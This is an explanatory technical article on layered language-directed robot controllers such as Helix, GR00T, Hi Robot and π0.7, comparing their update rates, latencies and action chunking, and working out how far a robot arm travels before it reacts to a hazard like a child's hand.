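# Update Rates in Language-Directed Robots and the Hazards That Arise Within One Subtask

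## How a language-directed robot is controlled, layer by layer

A language-directed robot takes a request in ordinary words and carries it out with arms, hands, wheels or legs, using cameras and other sensors to track its surroundings. Many current ones run on two kinds of neural network. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text or internal features. Developers train it mostly on internet data, so it can connect the word "bowl" with bowls of nearly every shape. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction and produces robot movements. Developers usually make one by training a VLM further on recordings of robots at work. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the name VLA to RT-2, a 2023 Google model that output robot movements as text.

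Many designs divide the control in two. An upper layer, usually a large VLM, interprets the scene and the request. A lower layer turns the upper layer's output and fresh sensor data into movements. Beneath both, a joint controller drives the motors. The request "Carry the bowls to the counter" is a convenient one to follow down this chain. It is among the sample commands in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, which describes the control system that the company Figure introduced for its humanoid robot in January 2026. (Figure has since released a successor, Helix 2.5, according to a Chinese news report, 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).)

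### From the spoken words to a command

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the company Physical Intelligence in which speech recognition software first transcribes what the user says and passes the text to the upper layer. The upper layer also receives images from cameras on the robot's base and wrists. From the text and images, it produces a short command that the lower layer can probably follow, but it produces no movement itself. For the bowls, the command might be "pick up the blue bowl", and a little later "put the bowl on the counter". Such a command is a subtask sentence, which specifies one short step of the task. Because the upper layer works from images as well as words, it can connect a remark like "that's not trash" with the object the speaker means.

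Kadam and Parsa write the whole policy, meaning the rule that maps observations to movements, as a product of two probabilities, one for each layer. Without the probabilities, it comes down to two steps:

$$z_t = \text{upper}(\text{request},\ \text{all images so far})$$

$$A_t = \text{lower}(z_t,\ \text{current images},\ \text{joint positions})$$

Here $z_t$ is what the upper layer passes down at time $t$, and $A_t$ represents the resulting movements. The request appears only in the upper layer's step. If someone says "carry the bowls to the counter, and mind the dog", and the upper layer outputs "pick up the blue bowl", then in a robot that follows the formula strictly, the lower layer doesn't receive the warning about the dog.

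Some designs are less strict. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) give a newer Physical Intelligence model both the overall task ("clean the kitchen") and the current subtask ("open the fridge door"). They point out that the subtask does not specify how the arm should grasp the handle, so they can add computer-generated pictures of how the scene should look a moment later. Similarly, "pick up the blue bowl" does not specify the grip, the path of the arm or the distance to keep from whoever is sitting at the table, so the lower layer has to determine all three.

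Other robots pass down a latent command, a vector or set of features that people cannot read directly. In Figure's *Helix*, the 2025 predecessor of Helix 02, the upper layer condenses the images, the robot's posture and the user's words into a single vector and stores it in shared memory, where the lower layer reads the latest version. The words "carry the bowls to the counter" may stay the same for many seconds, but the upper layer recomputes the vector from new images several times a second. A log of the words would therefore show a constant instruction over a period in which the signal that steers the arm had changed dozens of times.

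### From the command to the motors

The lower layer receives the subtask sentence or latent command and its own sensor readings. In Helix 02, these readings come from cameras in the head and palms, the joints, and fingertip sensors that register a force as small as three grams. From the command and these readings, the lower layer produces target positions for the legs, torso, head, arms and individual fingers. *τ0-VLA* (2026) presents another layered robot model, in which the upper policy determines which subtask is appropriate now and the lower policy determines how to execute it.

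The lower layer is often a much smaller network than the upper one. In the first Helix, the lower layer had 80 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and the upper layer had 7 billion. But both layers of Hi Robot start from the same VLM of 3 billion parameters.

Some lower layers also lack direct camera input. In NVIDIA's humanoid model *GR00T N1* (2025), the action module gets the joint state directly, but it gets camera images only as features computed by the VLM. For this reason, *OpenHelix* (Cui, Ding and colleagues, 2025) does not count it as a true two-system design, though NVIDIA describes it as one. If a hand appears beside the bowl, a lower layer with its own camera input can respond on its next pass, but one without it has to wait for the VLM to process the new image.

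What the lower layer puts out is usually an action chunk, a short run of future movements that it predicts in one go and the robot then executes in order:

$$A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$$

Each $a$ is one step, for instance a set of target joint positions, and $H$ is the number of steps. π0.7 predicts 50 steps and executes 15 or 25 of them before switching to a new chunk. On a robot that takes 50 steps a second, the prediction covers one second and the robot uses the first 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. Chunks reduce the build-up of small errors from one prediction to the next and keep the arm moving while the network computes, but the robot's view of the scene is older when it executes the last steps of a chunk than when it executes the first.

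A target position is still not a motor current. The joint controller makes the conversion, and in most of these robots it is a few lines of arithmetic known as a proportional-derivative (PD) controller:

$$\tau = k_p\,(q_{\text{des}} - q) - k_d\,\dot q$$

The torque $\tau$ on a joint grows with the distance between the desired position $q_{\text{des}}$ and the actual position $q$, and shrinks with the speed $\dot q$ at which the joint is moving toward the target. *Learning Whole-body Motor Skills for Humanoids* (2020) compares this to a spring with damping. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) multiplies the distance by $k_p = 140$ and the speed by $k_d = 10$ for the body joints. A stationary joint 0.1 radian (about six degrees) short of its target gets a torque of 14, in newton-metres if the values are in standard units. If the joint is moving toward the target at one radian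 per second, damping reduces the torque by 10, to 4. The bicycle's neural network sends new targets 50 times a second and its joint controller computes torques 8,000 times a second, so the controller computes 160 torques for each target.

The last conversion happens in the motor driver. *Hierarchical generative modelling for autonomous robots* (2023) gives it the same form once more, with current in place of torque:

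$$I = K_{P_2}(\tau^d - \tau) - K_{D_2}\,\dot\tau$$

At the last layer, the driver compares the desired torque $\tau^d$ with the measured torque $\tau$ and sets the motor current $I$ to reduce the difference.

Helix 02 adds another learned network, which Figure calls System 0, between the lower layer and the actuators. This 10-million-parameter network handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. Figure trained it on more than 1,000 hours of human motion.

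None of this arithmetic accounts for what the arm is touching. *See to Reach, Feel to Grasp* (2026) describes a robot hand whose controller computes each new finger command from its previous command rather than from the finger's measured position. When an object stops the finger, the command can keep moving toward its target. The gap between the commanded and actual positions then widens, and the motor presses harder. This helps the hand hold a bowl firmly, but the controller would respond the same way to a person's knuckle. Softening the springs is an obvious remedy, but it may also affect how the network performs. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) explains that a network trained by trial and error learns together with its joint controller, so engineers cannot treat the two independently.

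### Why the work is split

Large models bring wider knowledge to a task but take longer to run. The largest version of RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, produced one to three outputs a second, while small conventional robot policies produce about 50, according to Cui and colleagues. Figure describes VLMs as "general, but not fast" and ordinary robot policies as "fast but not general". Contact and balance require faster corrections than a VLM can make. Lifting a stack of bowls shifts a humanoid's weight, and a bowl that starts to slip hits the floor well within a second.

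If speed is the reason for the split, the split should help mainly when objects move. HiRT, an early two-layer model in which a slow VLM guides a fast vision policy, fits that expectation. *Physical AI* (2026) reports that it doubled the control frequency, did about as well as before on tasks with stationary objects, and raised success on tasks with moving ones from 48% to 75%. Cui and colleagues' simulated test of RoboFlamingo, a single-network model, is weaker evidence. RoboFlamingo succeeded in every trial with stationary objects and in none with moving ones, while a smaller policy succeeded in between 46% and 84% of trials with moving objects. But they attribute the failure mainly to the model's use of the six preceding images, which varied in a way its training had not prepared it for, which suggests a gap in training more than a lack of speed.

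Besides speed, a second reason to keep a separate VLM is to preserve its ability to reason. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, note that VLAs learn mainly from short recordings and cope badly with long tasks, and that training a VLM on robot movements often damages its reasoning. An upper layer that never has to produce movements doesn't need that training. In their tests, mostly on a simulated two-armed robot at a table, the size of the upper VLM made little difference. Its choices improved most when it worked through intermediate reasoning before answering, which helped in every comparison but took extra time.

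The split is common but not universal. Physical Intelligence's π0 maps images to movements in one network. Its successor, π0.5, also uses a single network, which first generates a sentence describing the subtask and then predicts matching movements.

Shi and colleagues justify running their upper layer more slowly partly by saying that its work is "less sensitive to quick changes in the environment". That seems right for choosing which bowl to take next. It is much less obvious for deciding whether to keep reaching when a child leans across the table, and robot safety depends heavily on which layer, if any, makes that decision.

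Engineers often call the upper layer System 2 and the lower layer System 1, after a psychological theory of two processes of thought in which System 1 is quick and automatic and System 2 is slow and deliberate. *Deep Neural Networks for Visual Reasoning* (2022) traces the theory to a 2000 paper by Stanovich and West, and *From Machine Learning to Robotics* (2021) credits Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* with making it popular. According to Cui and colleagues, the first VLA to borrow the theory was *A Dual Process VLA* (2024). They call the result a "personified explanation", and Shi and colleagues call it an analogy. The analogy misleads in a way that matters for safety, because in the psychological account System 2 steps in when the intuitions of System 1 prove insufficient. A robot's upper layer typically runs in a continuous loop, on a timer or at the end of a subtask,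 and nothing in the design guarantees that it will run early because the lower layer has met something strange.

### Update rate and latency

The update rate is how often a layer produces a new output, and its inverse, the refresh period, is the time between consecutive outputs. Latency is the time from taking an observation to having the output computed from it. A high update rate does not guarantee low latency. For example, an internet stream of a football match with about 50 new pictures a second has a refresh period of 20 milliseconds, but it may still show a goal half a minute after the radio reports it. Sending 100 pictures a second would not shorten that delay.

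A high control rate on a specification sheet does not show that a robot reacts quickly. Kadam and Parsa list one vision-language-action model that produces 71.4 actions a second with a latency of 0.11 seconds, which is consistent with the network producing about eight actions in each pass. Google's Gemini Robotics sends 50 commands a second but takes about a quarter of a second to turn a camera image into motion.

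### Where a subtask begins and ends

A subtask is one short step of a task, such as "pick up the blue bowl". Where one subtask ends and the next begins depends partly on the robot's design. Hi Robot's developers divided their recordings into skills that generally last one to three seconds. Other designs use longer steps. Helix 02, for example, accepts "Carry the bowls to the counter" as a single command, while another robot might need several.

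Hu and colleagues give the clearest general account, which they take from the options framework in reinforcement learning. An option is a course of action that comes with its own stopping rule. The subtask begins when the upper layer issues a sentence, and the lower layer works under that sentence until a termination condition is met. They compared several such conditions:

- A timer returns control to the upper layer at fixed intervals. Short intervals generally worked better but cost more computation, and they recommend four to eight seconds as a compromise.
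- A success detector returns control once the subtask looks complete. It did consistently well, though it had access to the simulator's internal state, which no real kitchen offers.
- The upper layer predicts in advance how long the subtask will take. This did worst, probably because the lower layer's execution time varies too much to predict.

Working systems combine these ideas. Hi Robot recomputes its sentence after one second or as soon as the user speaks. The new sentence may well be the same as the old one, in which case the subtask continues. The first Helix outputs an estimate of the percentage of the task completed along with its movements. The planner in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) fills in a field named "done", which a scheduler uses to keep or refresh the current subtask.

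Nearly all of these rules track time or progress. A success detector checks whether the bowl has reached the counter, and a dog underfoot does not change the result. The exception is Hi Robot, which also responds to the user's voice, but this helps only if somebody notices the danger and speaks in time. Otherwise the instruction stays the same until the step is finished or the timer runs out. The arm, the bowl and everyone in the kitchen keep moving in the meantime, so a hazard can arise before the robot receives its next instruction.

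## What the upper layer sends down, and how often

How long a robot goes without an update depends on what its upper layer sends down. In current designs this is usually a sentence, a latent command or a goal image, such as the computer-generated ones π0.7 can use. Robots with latent commands typically receive a new one about ten times a second, though the words behind those commands usually stay the same from one to the next. A sentence or goal image can stay in effect for one or several seconds.

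One way to compare the designs is to count the movement steps that the lower layer takes for each update from above:

$$N = f_{\text{lower}} \times T_{\text{upper}}$$

Here $f_{\text{lower}}$ is the number of steps per second and $T_{\text{upper}}$ is the number of seconds between the upper layer's updates. A robot that takes 50 steps a second and gets a new sentence every second takes 50 steps per sentence.

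### Latent commands

The upper layer of the first Helix runs at 7 to 9 hertz (updates per second), according to Figure, so it produces a new vector every 111 to 143 milliseconds. The much smaller lower layer runs at 200 hertz, so it takes 22 to 29 steps for each vector. At each step, it combines the newest vector with features from its own vision network and outputs targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head.

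The two layers run on separate graphics processors (GPUs) inside the robot, and the lower layer never waits for the upper one, so the arm keeps moving smoothly while the VLM computes. But if the VLM stalled, the lower layer could keep using the last vector 200 times a second, and Figure doesn't mention a time limit after which the robot would discard it.

Figure trained both layers together on about 500 hours of recordings of people operating the robots remotely. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the difference between the predicted movement and the operator's movement, and the correction reaches the upper layer through the vector. The numbers in the vector therefore come to represent whatever helps predict the movement, rather than quantities chosen by an engineer.

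Figure added the instructions after recording, by showing clips to another VLM and asking what instruction would have led to the robot's behavior. One instruction therefore covers a whole clip. At its normal rate, the upper layer would compute 21 to 27 different vectors from the same words in a three-second clip.

Suppose the instruction is "pick up the blue bowl" and somebody slides the bowl along the counter. The next vector comes from an image with the bowl in its new place, and the lower layer can also pick up the change through its own cameras. If somebody puts a hand in front of the bowl instead, the next vector comes from an image with the hand in it, but the arm may not stop. Helix learned by copying its operators, so it will probably stop for a hand only if the recordings contain enough similar cases or the VLM's general knowledge carries over. Figure reports no test of this. The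 refresh rate limits how soon the upper layer can contribute to a reaction, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will react.

Figure shows fast adjustments in a video demonstration of two robots putting away groceries together. The lower layer adapts to the other robot's changing movements while the upper layer's goal stays the same. This is encouraging, but the demonstration doesn't include measured reaction times, and each robot's partner was another robot under the same controller.

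In Helix 02, the lower layer still runs at 200 hertz, but Figure gives no rate for the upper layer. The balance layer runs at 1,000 hertz, so it completes five cycles for every target from the layer above it. If the upper layer still ran at 7 to 9 hertz, the balance layer would complete 111 to 143 cycles for each latent command. The balance layer receives the joint state and the motion of the robot's base, but no camera images.

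Instructions have become longer. Figure contrasts "Pick up the ketchup", a typical command for the first Helix, with "Walk to the dishwasher and open it". In its main demonstration of Helix 02, the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes with 61 separate actions, an average of just under four seconds each. At its old rate, the upper layer would send about 28 to 35 latent commands during an average action. A command to walk somewhere and open something covers at least two actions, so the words may stay the same for even longer.

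GR00T N1 has a narrower gap between its layers' update rates. Its VLM runs at 10 hertz and its action module produces movements at 120 hertz, which gives 12 steps per VLM update. The VLM passes down a vector for each small piece of the image and the text, rather than a single vector. Each camera frame accounts for 64 pieces.

The 120 hertz must count individual actions rather than chunks. *GR00T N1* reports that the model takes 63.9 milliseconds to compute a chunk of 16 actions on an NVIDIA L40, a data-center GPU, so it can compute at most about 16 chunks per second if it computes them one after another. Sixteen actions at 120 per second last 133 milliseconds, which is longer than the VLM's refresh period of 100 milliseconds. A robot that executed every chunk to the end would still have four actions left when newer features became available.

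NVIDIA has since released GR00T N1.7, which has the same basic division into a VLM and an action module. Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor* gives timings for it on a computer small enough to fit inside a robot. One complete pass takes about 126 milliseconds with ordinary software (8 passes a second) and 39.9 milliseconds after optimization (25 a second).

The gain comes from storing many of the network's numbers in 4 or 8 bits instead of 16 or 32, and from cutting repeated work. The action module starts from random numbers and refines them into a chunk of movements in four rounds. All four rounds use the same features from the VLM, so the optimized software does the calculations that depend only on those features once and reuses the results. The VLM's time falls from 47.7 to 13.6 milliseconds and the action module's from 68.2 to 17.2. Jetson AI Lab found no measurable loss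 in task success.

These timings are for one camera and the computer's highest power setting, so a robot with several cameras or a limited battery may well be slower. They also describe something different from GR00T N1's 120 hertz. Each pass of N1.7 runs the VLM and then the action module, so the features and the chunk refresh together. The number of steps per update is therefore the number of actions the robot takes from each chunk. Jetson AI Lab sets this number to eight in a comparison with recorded movements, but doesn't give the rate at which a robot would execute the actions, so the eight steps can't be converted into a time.

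### What "reasoning" refreshes ten times a second

The upper layers of Helix and GR00T N1 produce new features roughly ten times a second, while the instruction stays fixed for seconds. People sometimes describe the two as reasoning every few seconds and moving quickly in between, which understates the upper layer's update rate by more than a factor of ten. The confusion is understandable because the name System 2 suggests slow deliberation, and some other layered robots do wait several seconds before choosing the next step.

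Each of Helix's ten updates a second is one pass through a network, which turns the latest images and the same words into features, so it would be misleading to say that Helix reconsiders its task each time. Neither Figure's description of Helix nor NVIDIA's description of GR00T N1 includes a step in which the upper layer writes out its reasoning about what to do before the lower layer acts. NVIDIA takes GR00T N1's features from the twelfth layer of its language model instead of the last, because this made the system faster and more successful. A language model produces words from its last layer, so GR00T N1 moves the arm without producing any.

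NVIDIA's *EARLY ACCESS*, the announcement of GR00T N1.7, advertises structured reasoning about tasks and subtasks, intended to keep the robot on course through long sequences. In the Jetson benchmark, Jetson AI Lab timed the path from images, robot state and a given instruction to a chunk of actions, so the 25 passes a second shouldn't be read as 25 rounds of such reasoning.

For safety, how soon new visual information can change the movement is therefore a separate question from how soon the robot can receive a different instruction. In the first Helix, a new image can affect the latent command within a fraction of a second, and the lower layer also receives its own images. A different instruction has to come from the user or from whatever software sequences the commands, and Figure publishes no interval for these instructions.

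### Sentences

In Hi Robot, the upper layer produces words, and each update can change both the goal and the description of the scene. Shi and colleagues use a one-second timer and short skills, so the upper layer typically produces about one to three sentences during a skill. At one sentence per second, the lower layer of a robot controlled at 50 hertz, for example, takes 50 steps per update.

In Hi Robot, the lower layer receives the camera images itself and predicts new chunks more often than the upper layer produces sentences. The upper layer therefore doesn't have to report that the bowl has moved ten centimeters to the left, which it couldn't do with a sentence. It can use a sentence to replace "pick up the bowl" with "put the bowl down". A latent command may also be able to make this kind of change, but a person can see the change in the log if it is made with a sentence.

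Sending sentences more often also creates more chances to send a bad one. Hi Robot's upper layer computes each sentence from the current images and the user's request, and its formula doesn't include the previous sentence. So the instruction can change in the middle of a movement even if nothing in the kitchen has changed. Shi and colleagues saw something like this when they replaced their upper layer with GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI that they had not trained on robot data. Its commands included "pick up bermuda triangle", and it sometimes issued commands to pick up a new object while the gripper was still full, or moved on to another task too early.

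A human evaluator who did not know which system was running scored 20 trials per task for each system. Hi Robot's own upper layer chose correct instructions over 40% more often on average than GPT-4o. When a human expert supplied the instructions, the lower layer carried them out almost without error, so most failures in these tasks came from the choice of instruction. GPT-4o is now an old model, and its error rate is weak evidence about current ones. Any model that makes a fresh choice every second would still sometimes change the instruction for no good reason, though a better model would do so less often.

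If the user interrupts, for example by saying "leave it alone", the upper layer can compose a spoken reply along with the command. The software removes the reply before passing the command down. The user then has to signal when the robot may go back to its previous command.

### Goal images

The goal images in π0.7 come from a separate image generator, which Ai and colleagues built from a 14-billion-parameter model. The generator takes the current camera views and the subtask sentence and produces up to three pictures of how the scene should look after the subtask. A person can look at a goal image, which is an advantage over a latent command.

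The robot requests new goal images when the subtask changes or when four seconds have passed since the last ones, whichever comes first. Most of the robots take 50 steps a second, so four seconds is 200 steps. The UR5e, a heavier pair of arms, runs at 20 steps a second, so four seconds is 80 steps. The actual interval can be slightly longer, because the timer starts when an image is complete and the generator needs time to make the next one. The generator runs in a separate thread, and the lower layer keeps using the old images until the new ones are ready.

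The lower layer executes those steps from several predictions. A robot running at 50 steps a second starts a new chunk every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, so it uses about 8 to 13 chunks for every goal image. The UR5e takes 0.75 or 1.25 seconds to execute 15 or 25 steps from each chunk, so it uses only three to five chunks per image. With 25 steps, the UR5e spends longer on one chunk than Hi Robot spends on a sentence, so one robot's "fast" layer can update less often than another's "slow" layer.

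A goal image can also go out of date in a way that a sentence can't. If a child puts a glass on the counter one second after the image appears, the instruction "put the bowl on the counter" is still reasonable, but the image shows an empty counter and may stay out of date for another three seconds or more. The lower layer also receives camera images that show the glass, so its two visual inputs conflict.

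Ai and colleagues trained the model with real images from up to four seconds ahead, images from the end of the subtask, and images from the generator, so that it could handle goals that varied in quality and in how far ahead they were. This should help when a goal image is a little early, late or blurred. It is less clear that it helps when the image leaves out something that has just arrived, since the real future images in the training data would normally have included it.

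### Calls from a separate reasoning model

Some developers use one model for movement and put a general reasoning model above it. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning") is a model for this upper position. It sends down function calls, each with a name and some details, such as "navigate" with the name of a place. Like a subtask sentence, a function call can be read by people and normally stays in force until the step is over.

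Google's developer guide *Robotics with streaming* explains how to send the model live video, at a maximum of one image per second. Images alone don't cause the model to respond, so the robot's software must also send text or audio to start a new turn of reasoning. Developers must mark physical actions as "blocking", so that the model waits for the robot to finish one action before choosing the next. If a robot runs at 50 control steps per second and takes ten seconds to cross the kitchen, it executes 500 control steps on one function call.

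The model can still observe the robot during this time. Google recommends a "heartbeat", a small piece of code that sends the latest image and a short prompt every second and can keep running while the robot moves. This lets the model monitor whether a grasp is secure or a liquid is going where it should. Google writes that the model can then react "the moment the outcome becomes clear", but at one image per second, the outcome may have been clear for almost a second before the model receives an image of it.

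The prompt in Google's example gives the model a short list of responses. If the step is going well, or if there is no task, the model calls "ack" (acknowledge). If the step is complete, it calls for the next one, and if the whole task is complete, it resets and informs the user. The list has no response for a child who has walked into the robot's path. A developer could add a stop function, but Google's guide does not specify whether the model could call it while a blocking action was in progress.

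The sample program runs the heartbeat and the code that carries out function calls in the same loop, which can do only one thing at a time. Its placeholder for the robot action returns immediately, but if a developer replaces it with ordinary code that waits until the robot has arrived, the heartbeat stops for the whole trip. A developer who tested only with the placeholder would probably not notice the problem. Running the robot action in a separate thread would avoid it.

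NVIDIA's GR00T 2, introduced on November 9, 2026, uses a similar arrangement. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes it as a world action model, which anticipates how the robot's actions will change its surroundings. AI agents can call it through a programming interface to run skills one after another and recover from errors. GR00T 2 thus adds readable calls from a separate model on top of a fast movement model.

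Published rates for GR00T 2 are sparse. 易 (2026) reports in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* that the lighter Turbo version needs about 124 milliseconds for each action prediction on a humanoid's onboard computer, or about eight predictions a second. A faster whole-body controller then turns these predictions into motion. The reasoning model plans the task and checks progress, but neither Docca nor 易 gives the interval between its checks. NVIDIA planned to release the model's weights and code in December 2026, which may reveal that interval.

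The checks help with the task. In a test with three kinds of toys, the robot assembled each kind successfully in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts with the reasoning model, and in 71 to 84 without it. If a part falls, the reasoning model can call another tool to deal with it and then continue. A slow model can do this well, because a part on the table will usually still be there several seconds later. The test provides much less evidence about hazards that involve people.

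Strong general models can be very slow in this role. 易 also describes an NVIDIA study of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, which completed 74.8% of the tasks in a simulated robot benchmark but took an average of 18.56 seconds to work out each action. If GPT-6 Astra took that long to choose each instruction for GR00T 2 Turbo, the smaller model could make about 150 predictions between instructions. A short instruction would perhaps take less time to produce than an action, so this figure is more an illustration of how large the gap could be than an estimate for any existing robot.

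### The published rates compared

The table gives the published rates for each system. "Undisclosed" means that the developer's description or the benchmark discussed above gives no rate.

| System | What the upper layer sends | When it refreshes | Lower-layer rate | Lower-layer steps per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | One latent vector | 7–9 Hz | 200 Hz | 22–29 |
| Helix 02 | Latent commands | Undisclosed | 200 Hz, with a 1,000 Hz balance layer below | Unknown |
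| GR00T N1 | Latent features | 10 Hz | 120 Hz | 12 |
| GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor | Latent features | 8–25 Hz, depending on the software | Undisclosed | 8 in a test on recorded movements |
| GR00T 2 Turbo | Calls from a reasoning model | Undisclosed | About 8 predictions a second, then a controller at an undisclosed rate | Unknown |
| Hi Robot | A sentence | After 1 second or when the user intervenes | Depends on the robot | 50 on a 50 Hz robot |
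| π0.7 | A sentence and goal images | Images: on a new subtask or after 4 seconds | 20 or 50 Hz | Up to about 80 or 200 per image |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2, streaming | A function call | When the current action ends; at most 1 image a second in the meantime | Depends on the robot | At least 50 per image on a 50 Hz robot |

The last column counts movements, not all of which use a new camera image. During the 22 to 29 steps that Helix takes on one vector, its lower layer reads the latest camera images and joint positions at every step, although several steps may share an image if the cameras run slower than 200 hertz. GR00T N1 takes 12 steps per update, but it computes them together in a chunk, from features that the VLM has already produced. GR00T N1 may therefore take longer than Helix to respond to a new image, even though it takes fewer steps per update.

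## How old the information is when the robot acts

The rates in the table show how often new information can reach the arm, but not how old it is by then. That depends on the refresh period, written $T$ below, and the latency, $L$. If a layer takes one observation for each output at regular intervals, $T$ is also the time between observations. Two further quantities describe the result:

- The action age is the time between an observation and the moment the robot executes an action computed from it.
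- The response time is the time from an event in the world to the first change in the robot's motion that the event causes.

Liu and Thapa Magar (2026), in *When Delay Meets Drift*, write the action age as:

$$A = t_{\text{exec}} - t_{\text{obs}}$$

Every action in a chunk comes from the same observation. When the robot performs an action, the age of that observation is the latency plus the time the robot took to reach the action in the chunk. If a robot needs 0.1 seconds to compute a chunk and then executes half a second of it, it acts on information between 0.1 and 0.6 seconds old, even if the motors get a new target every 20 milliseconds.

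### From an event to a stopped hand

Suppose an upper layer observes the kitchen once a second and needs 0.3 seconds to produce a sentence. The one-second period matches Hi Robot's timer. The 0.3-second latency is about what Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured in *FASTER* for a complete pass of π0.5 on an RTX 4060, a consumer graphics card.

At time zero, the upper layer takes an image of an empty counter. A moment later, a child puts a hand beside the bowl. The sentence that comes out at 0.3 seconds still reflects the empty counter. The next image, at 1 second, shows the child's hand, and the sentence computed from it is ready at 1.3 seconds. The wait is almost $T + L$. If the child had reached in just before an image, the wait would have been only $L$:

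$$L \le t_{\text{wait}} \le T + L$$

Lu and colleagues point out that if the event is equally likely to happen at any moment, the waiting times are spread evenly between these limits. The average wait is then $L + T/2$, or 0.8 seconds here. A robot hand moving at 0.5 meters per second travels 15 centimeters during the shortest wait, 40 during the average wait and 65 during the longest.

A new sentence does not stop the hand at once, because the lower layer also has a refresh period and a latency. Suppose the lower layer executes 25 steps from each chunk at 50 steps a second, as π0.7 can, and starts computing the next chunk 0.1 seconds before the current one ends. If the new sentence arrives just after that computation starts, the robot finishes the current chunk and then executes another half second of actions computed from the old sentence.

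The arm also needs time to brake. At a constant deceleration $a$, a hand moving at speed $v$ stops after $v/a$ seconds and covers $v^2/2a$ meters. The last step below uses an illustrative deceleration of 2 meters per second squared, since real arms and loads differ.

| Step | Longest time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next image | 1.0 s | 50 cm |
| Compute the new sentence | 0.3 s | 15 cm |
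| Execute actions computed from the old sentence | 0.6 s | 30 cm |
| Brake | 0.25 s | 6 cm |
| Total | 2.15 s | 101 cm |

The response time in this example is 1.9 seconds, because the motion first changes when braking starts. Many reaches across a counter are shorter than a meter, so in the worst case the hand arrives before the new sentence affects it. With average waits, the hand still covers about 64 centimeters.

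The calculation assumes that only the upper layer reacts to the child. A lower layer with its own cameras could start braking within 0.6 seconds and stop the robot's hand within 36 centimeters, but only if it has been trained to stop for a child's hand.

### Why published latencies differ

The latency of a robot depends on much more than its model. For π0.5 on an RTX 4090 graphics card, Lu and colleagues report 80 milliseconds, while Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025) report 32 in *VLASH*. Tang and colleagues used a single camera image and heavily optimized software, and Lu and colleagues also count communication and data preparation. Liu and Thapa Magar report 221 milliseconds on an older, slower RTX 3080. A developer who takes a latency figure from another group's paper could therefore be wrong by a factor of several.

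Part of the delay arises outside the model. Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025) breaks down the latency of a mobile robot that sends its images to a separate computer. The model takes 97 milliseconds, and the network connection, image resizing and other work add about 42, for a total of 139. Cameras can add further delay, which *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) lists among the problems that the Realtime-VLA V2 system addresses.

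The longest wait also depends on how the robot schedules its computation. In synchronous execution, the robot executes a chunk, then stands still while the network computes the next one. Physical Intelligence ran π0 and π0.5 this way at first. The time between observations is the latency $L$ plus the execution time $E$, so the longest wait is $2L + E$. In asynchronous execution, the network computes the next chunk while the arm is still moving. The longest wait falls to $L + E$, or to $2L$ if the network starts a new pass as soon as it finishes the last one.

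Estimates of the benefit of asynchronous execution vary widely. Lu and colleagues calculate that it shortens the average response time by only half the latency, for example from 622 to 470 milliseconds for π0.5 on the RTX 4060. Tang and colleagues report an improvement of up to 11.8 times, with the worst-case response time falling from 546 to 46 milliseconds on a data-center GPU.

Most of the difference comes from Tang and colleagues' choice of comparison, a synchronous robot that executes half a second of actions from each chunk. Those actions account for 500 of the 546 milliseconds. If the robot executed only two steps (40 milliseconds), its worst case would be about 86 milliseconds, but it would stand still for more than a third of the time. Asynchronous execution therefore helps mainly by letting the robot look more often without jerky motion.

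### Old images and old instructions

A robot can act on an old image or an old instruction, and the two problems call for different remedies. Suppose the instruction is "pick up the blue bowl." If somebody slides the bowl ten centimeters along the counter while the network is computing, the instruction is still correct, but the arm reaches for the bowl's old position because the movement is based on an old image. If a child puts a hand in the bowl instead, a lower layer with current images may follow the bowl perfectly and still be wrong to pick it up, because the instruction was given before the hand was there.

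A faster lower layer helps the robot respond to the bowl that moved, but it does little to protect the child unless it has also learned when to abandon an instruction. Sending latent commands more often doesn't solve this either, because the language instruction they are based on usually stays the same.

Both problems can occur in the same robot. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Acting While Understanding*, split existing VLAs into a slow understanding module and a fast action module. In their version of UniVLA, the action module can run 35.6 times a second on a server. It reads the current joint positions and the robot's recent actions at every control step, but only the understanding module processes images, and it does so three to five times a second.

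Because this module starts a new pass as soon as it finishes the last one, a change in the scene can take about 0.4 to 0.67 seconds to reach the action module. The language instruction doesn't change during a run. The robot recomputes its actions 35.6 times a second, but each time it uses joint positions that are almost current, an image that may be half a second old, and the instruction it received at the start of the task.

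### How designers compensate for old images

Asynchronous execution creates a problem when one chunk replaces another. The new chunk is based on an observation made before the switch and may follow a different plan, such as passing a cup on the left instead of the right. An abrupt switch can make the arm jerk. Averaging the two plans may be worse, because the average of a left path and a right path leads straight into the cup.

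Physical Intelligence uses real-time chunking to handle the delay while the network computes a new chunk of actions. If that takes three control steps, the robot will have executed three more actions from the old chunk by the time the new one is ready. The software therefore fixes the first three actions of the new chunk to those old values and generates the rest to continue smoothly from them, much as image generators fill in a missing part of a picture. The later actions where the two chunks overlap also influence the result, but more weakly, so the plan can still change.

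According to *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025), a robot that should switch to a new chunk of actions at step $j$ must start computing that chunk at step $j - d$, where $d$ is the number of control steps the computation takes. At 50 steps a second, a latency of 139 milliseconds covers almost seven steps. This network cannot use anything the cameras record during those steps to change them.

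Physical Intelligence tested real-time chunking on six real tasks, with ten runs per task at each level of delay. It measured throughput, the share of substeps completed divided by the duration. Throughput fell sharply with synchronous execution as the delay grew, but stayed the same with real-time chunking even after the researchers added 200 milliseconds, which brought the total delay on a mobile robot to more than a third of a second. The robots could still strike a match and plug in an Ethernet cable.

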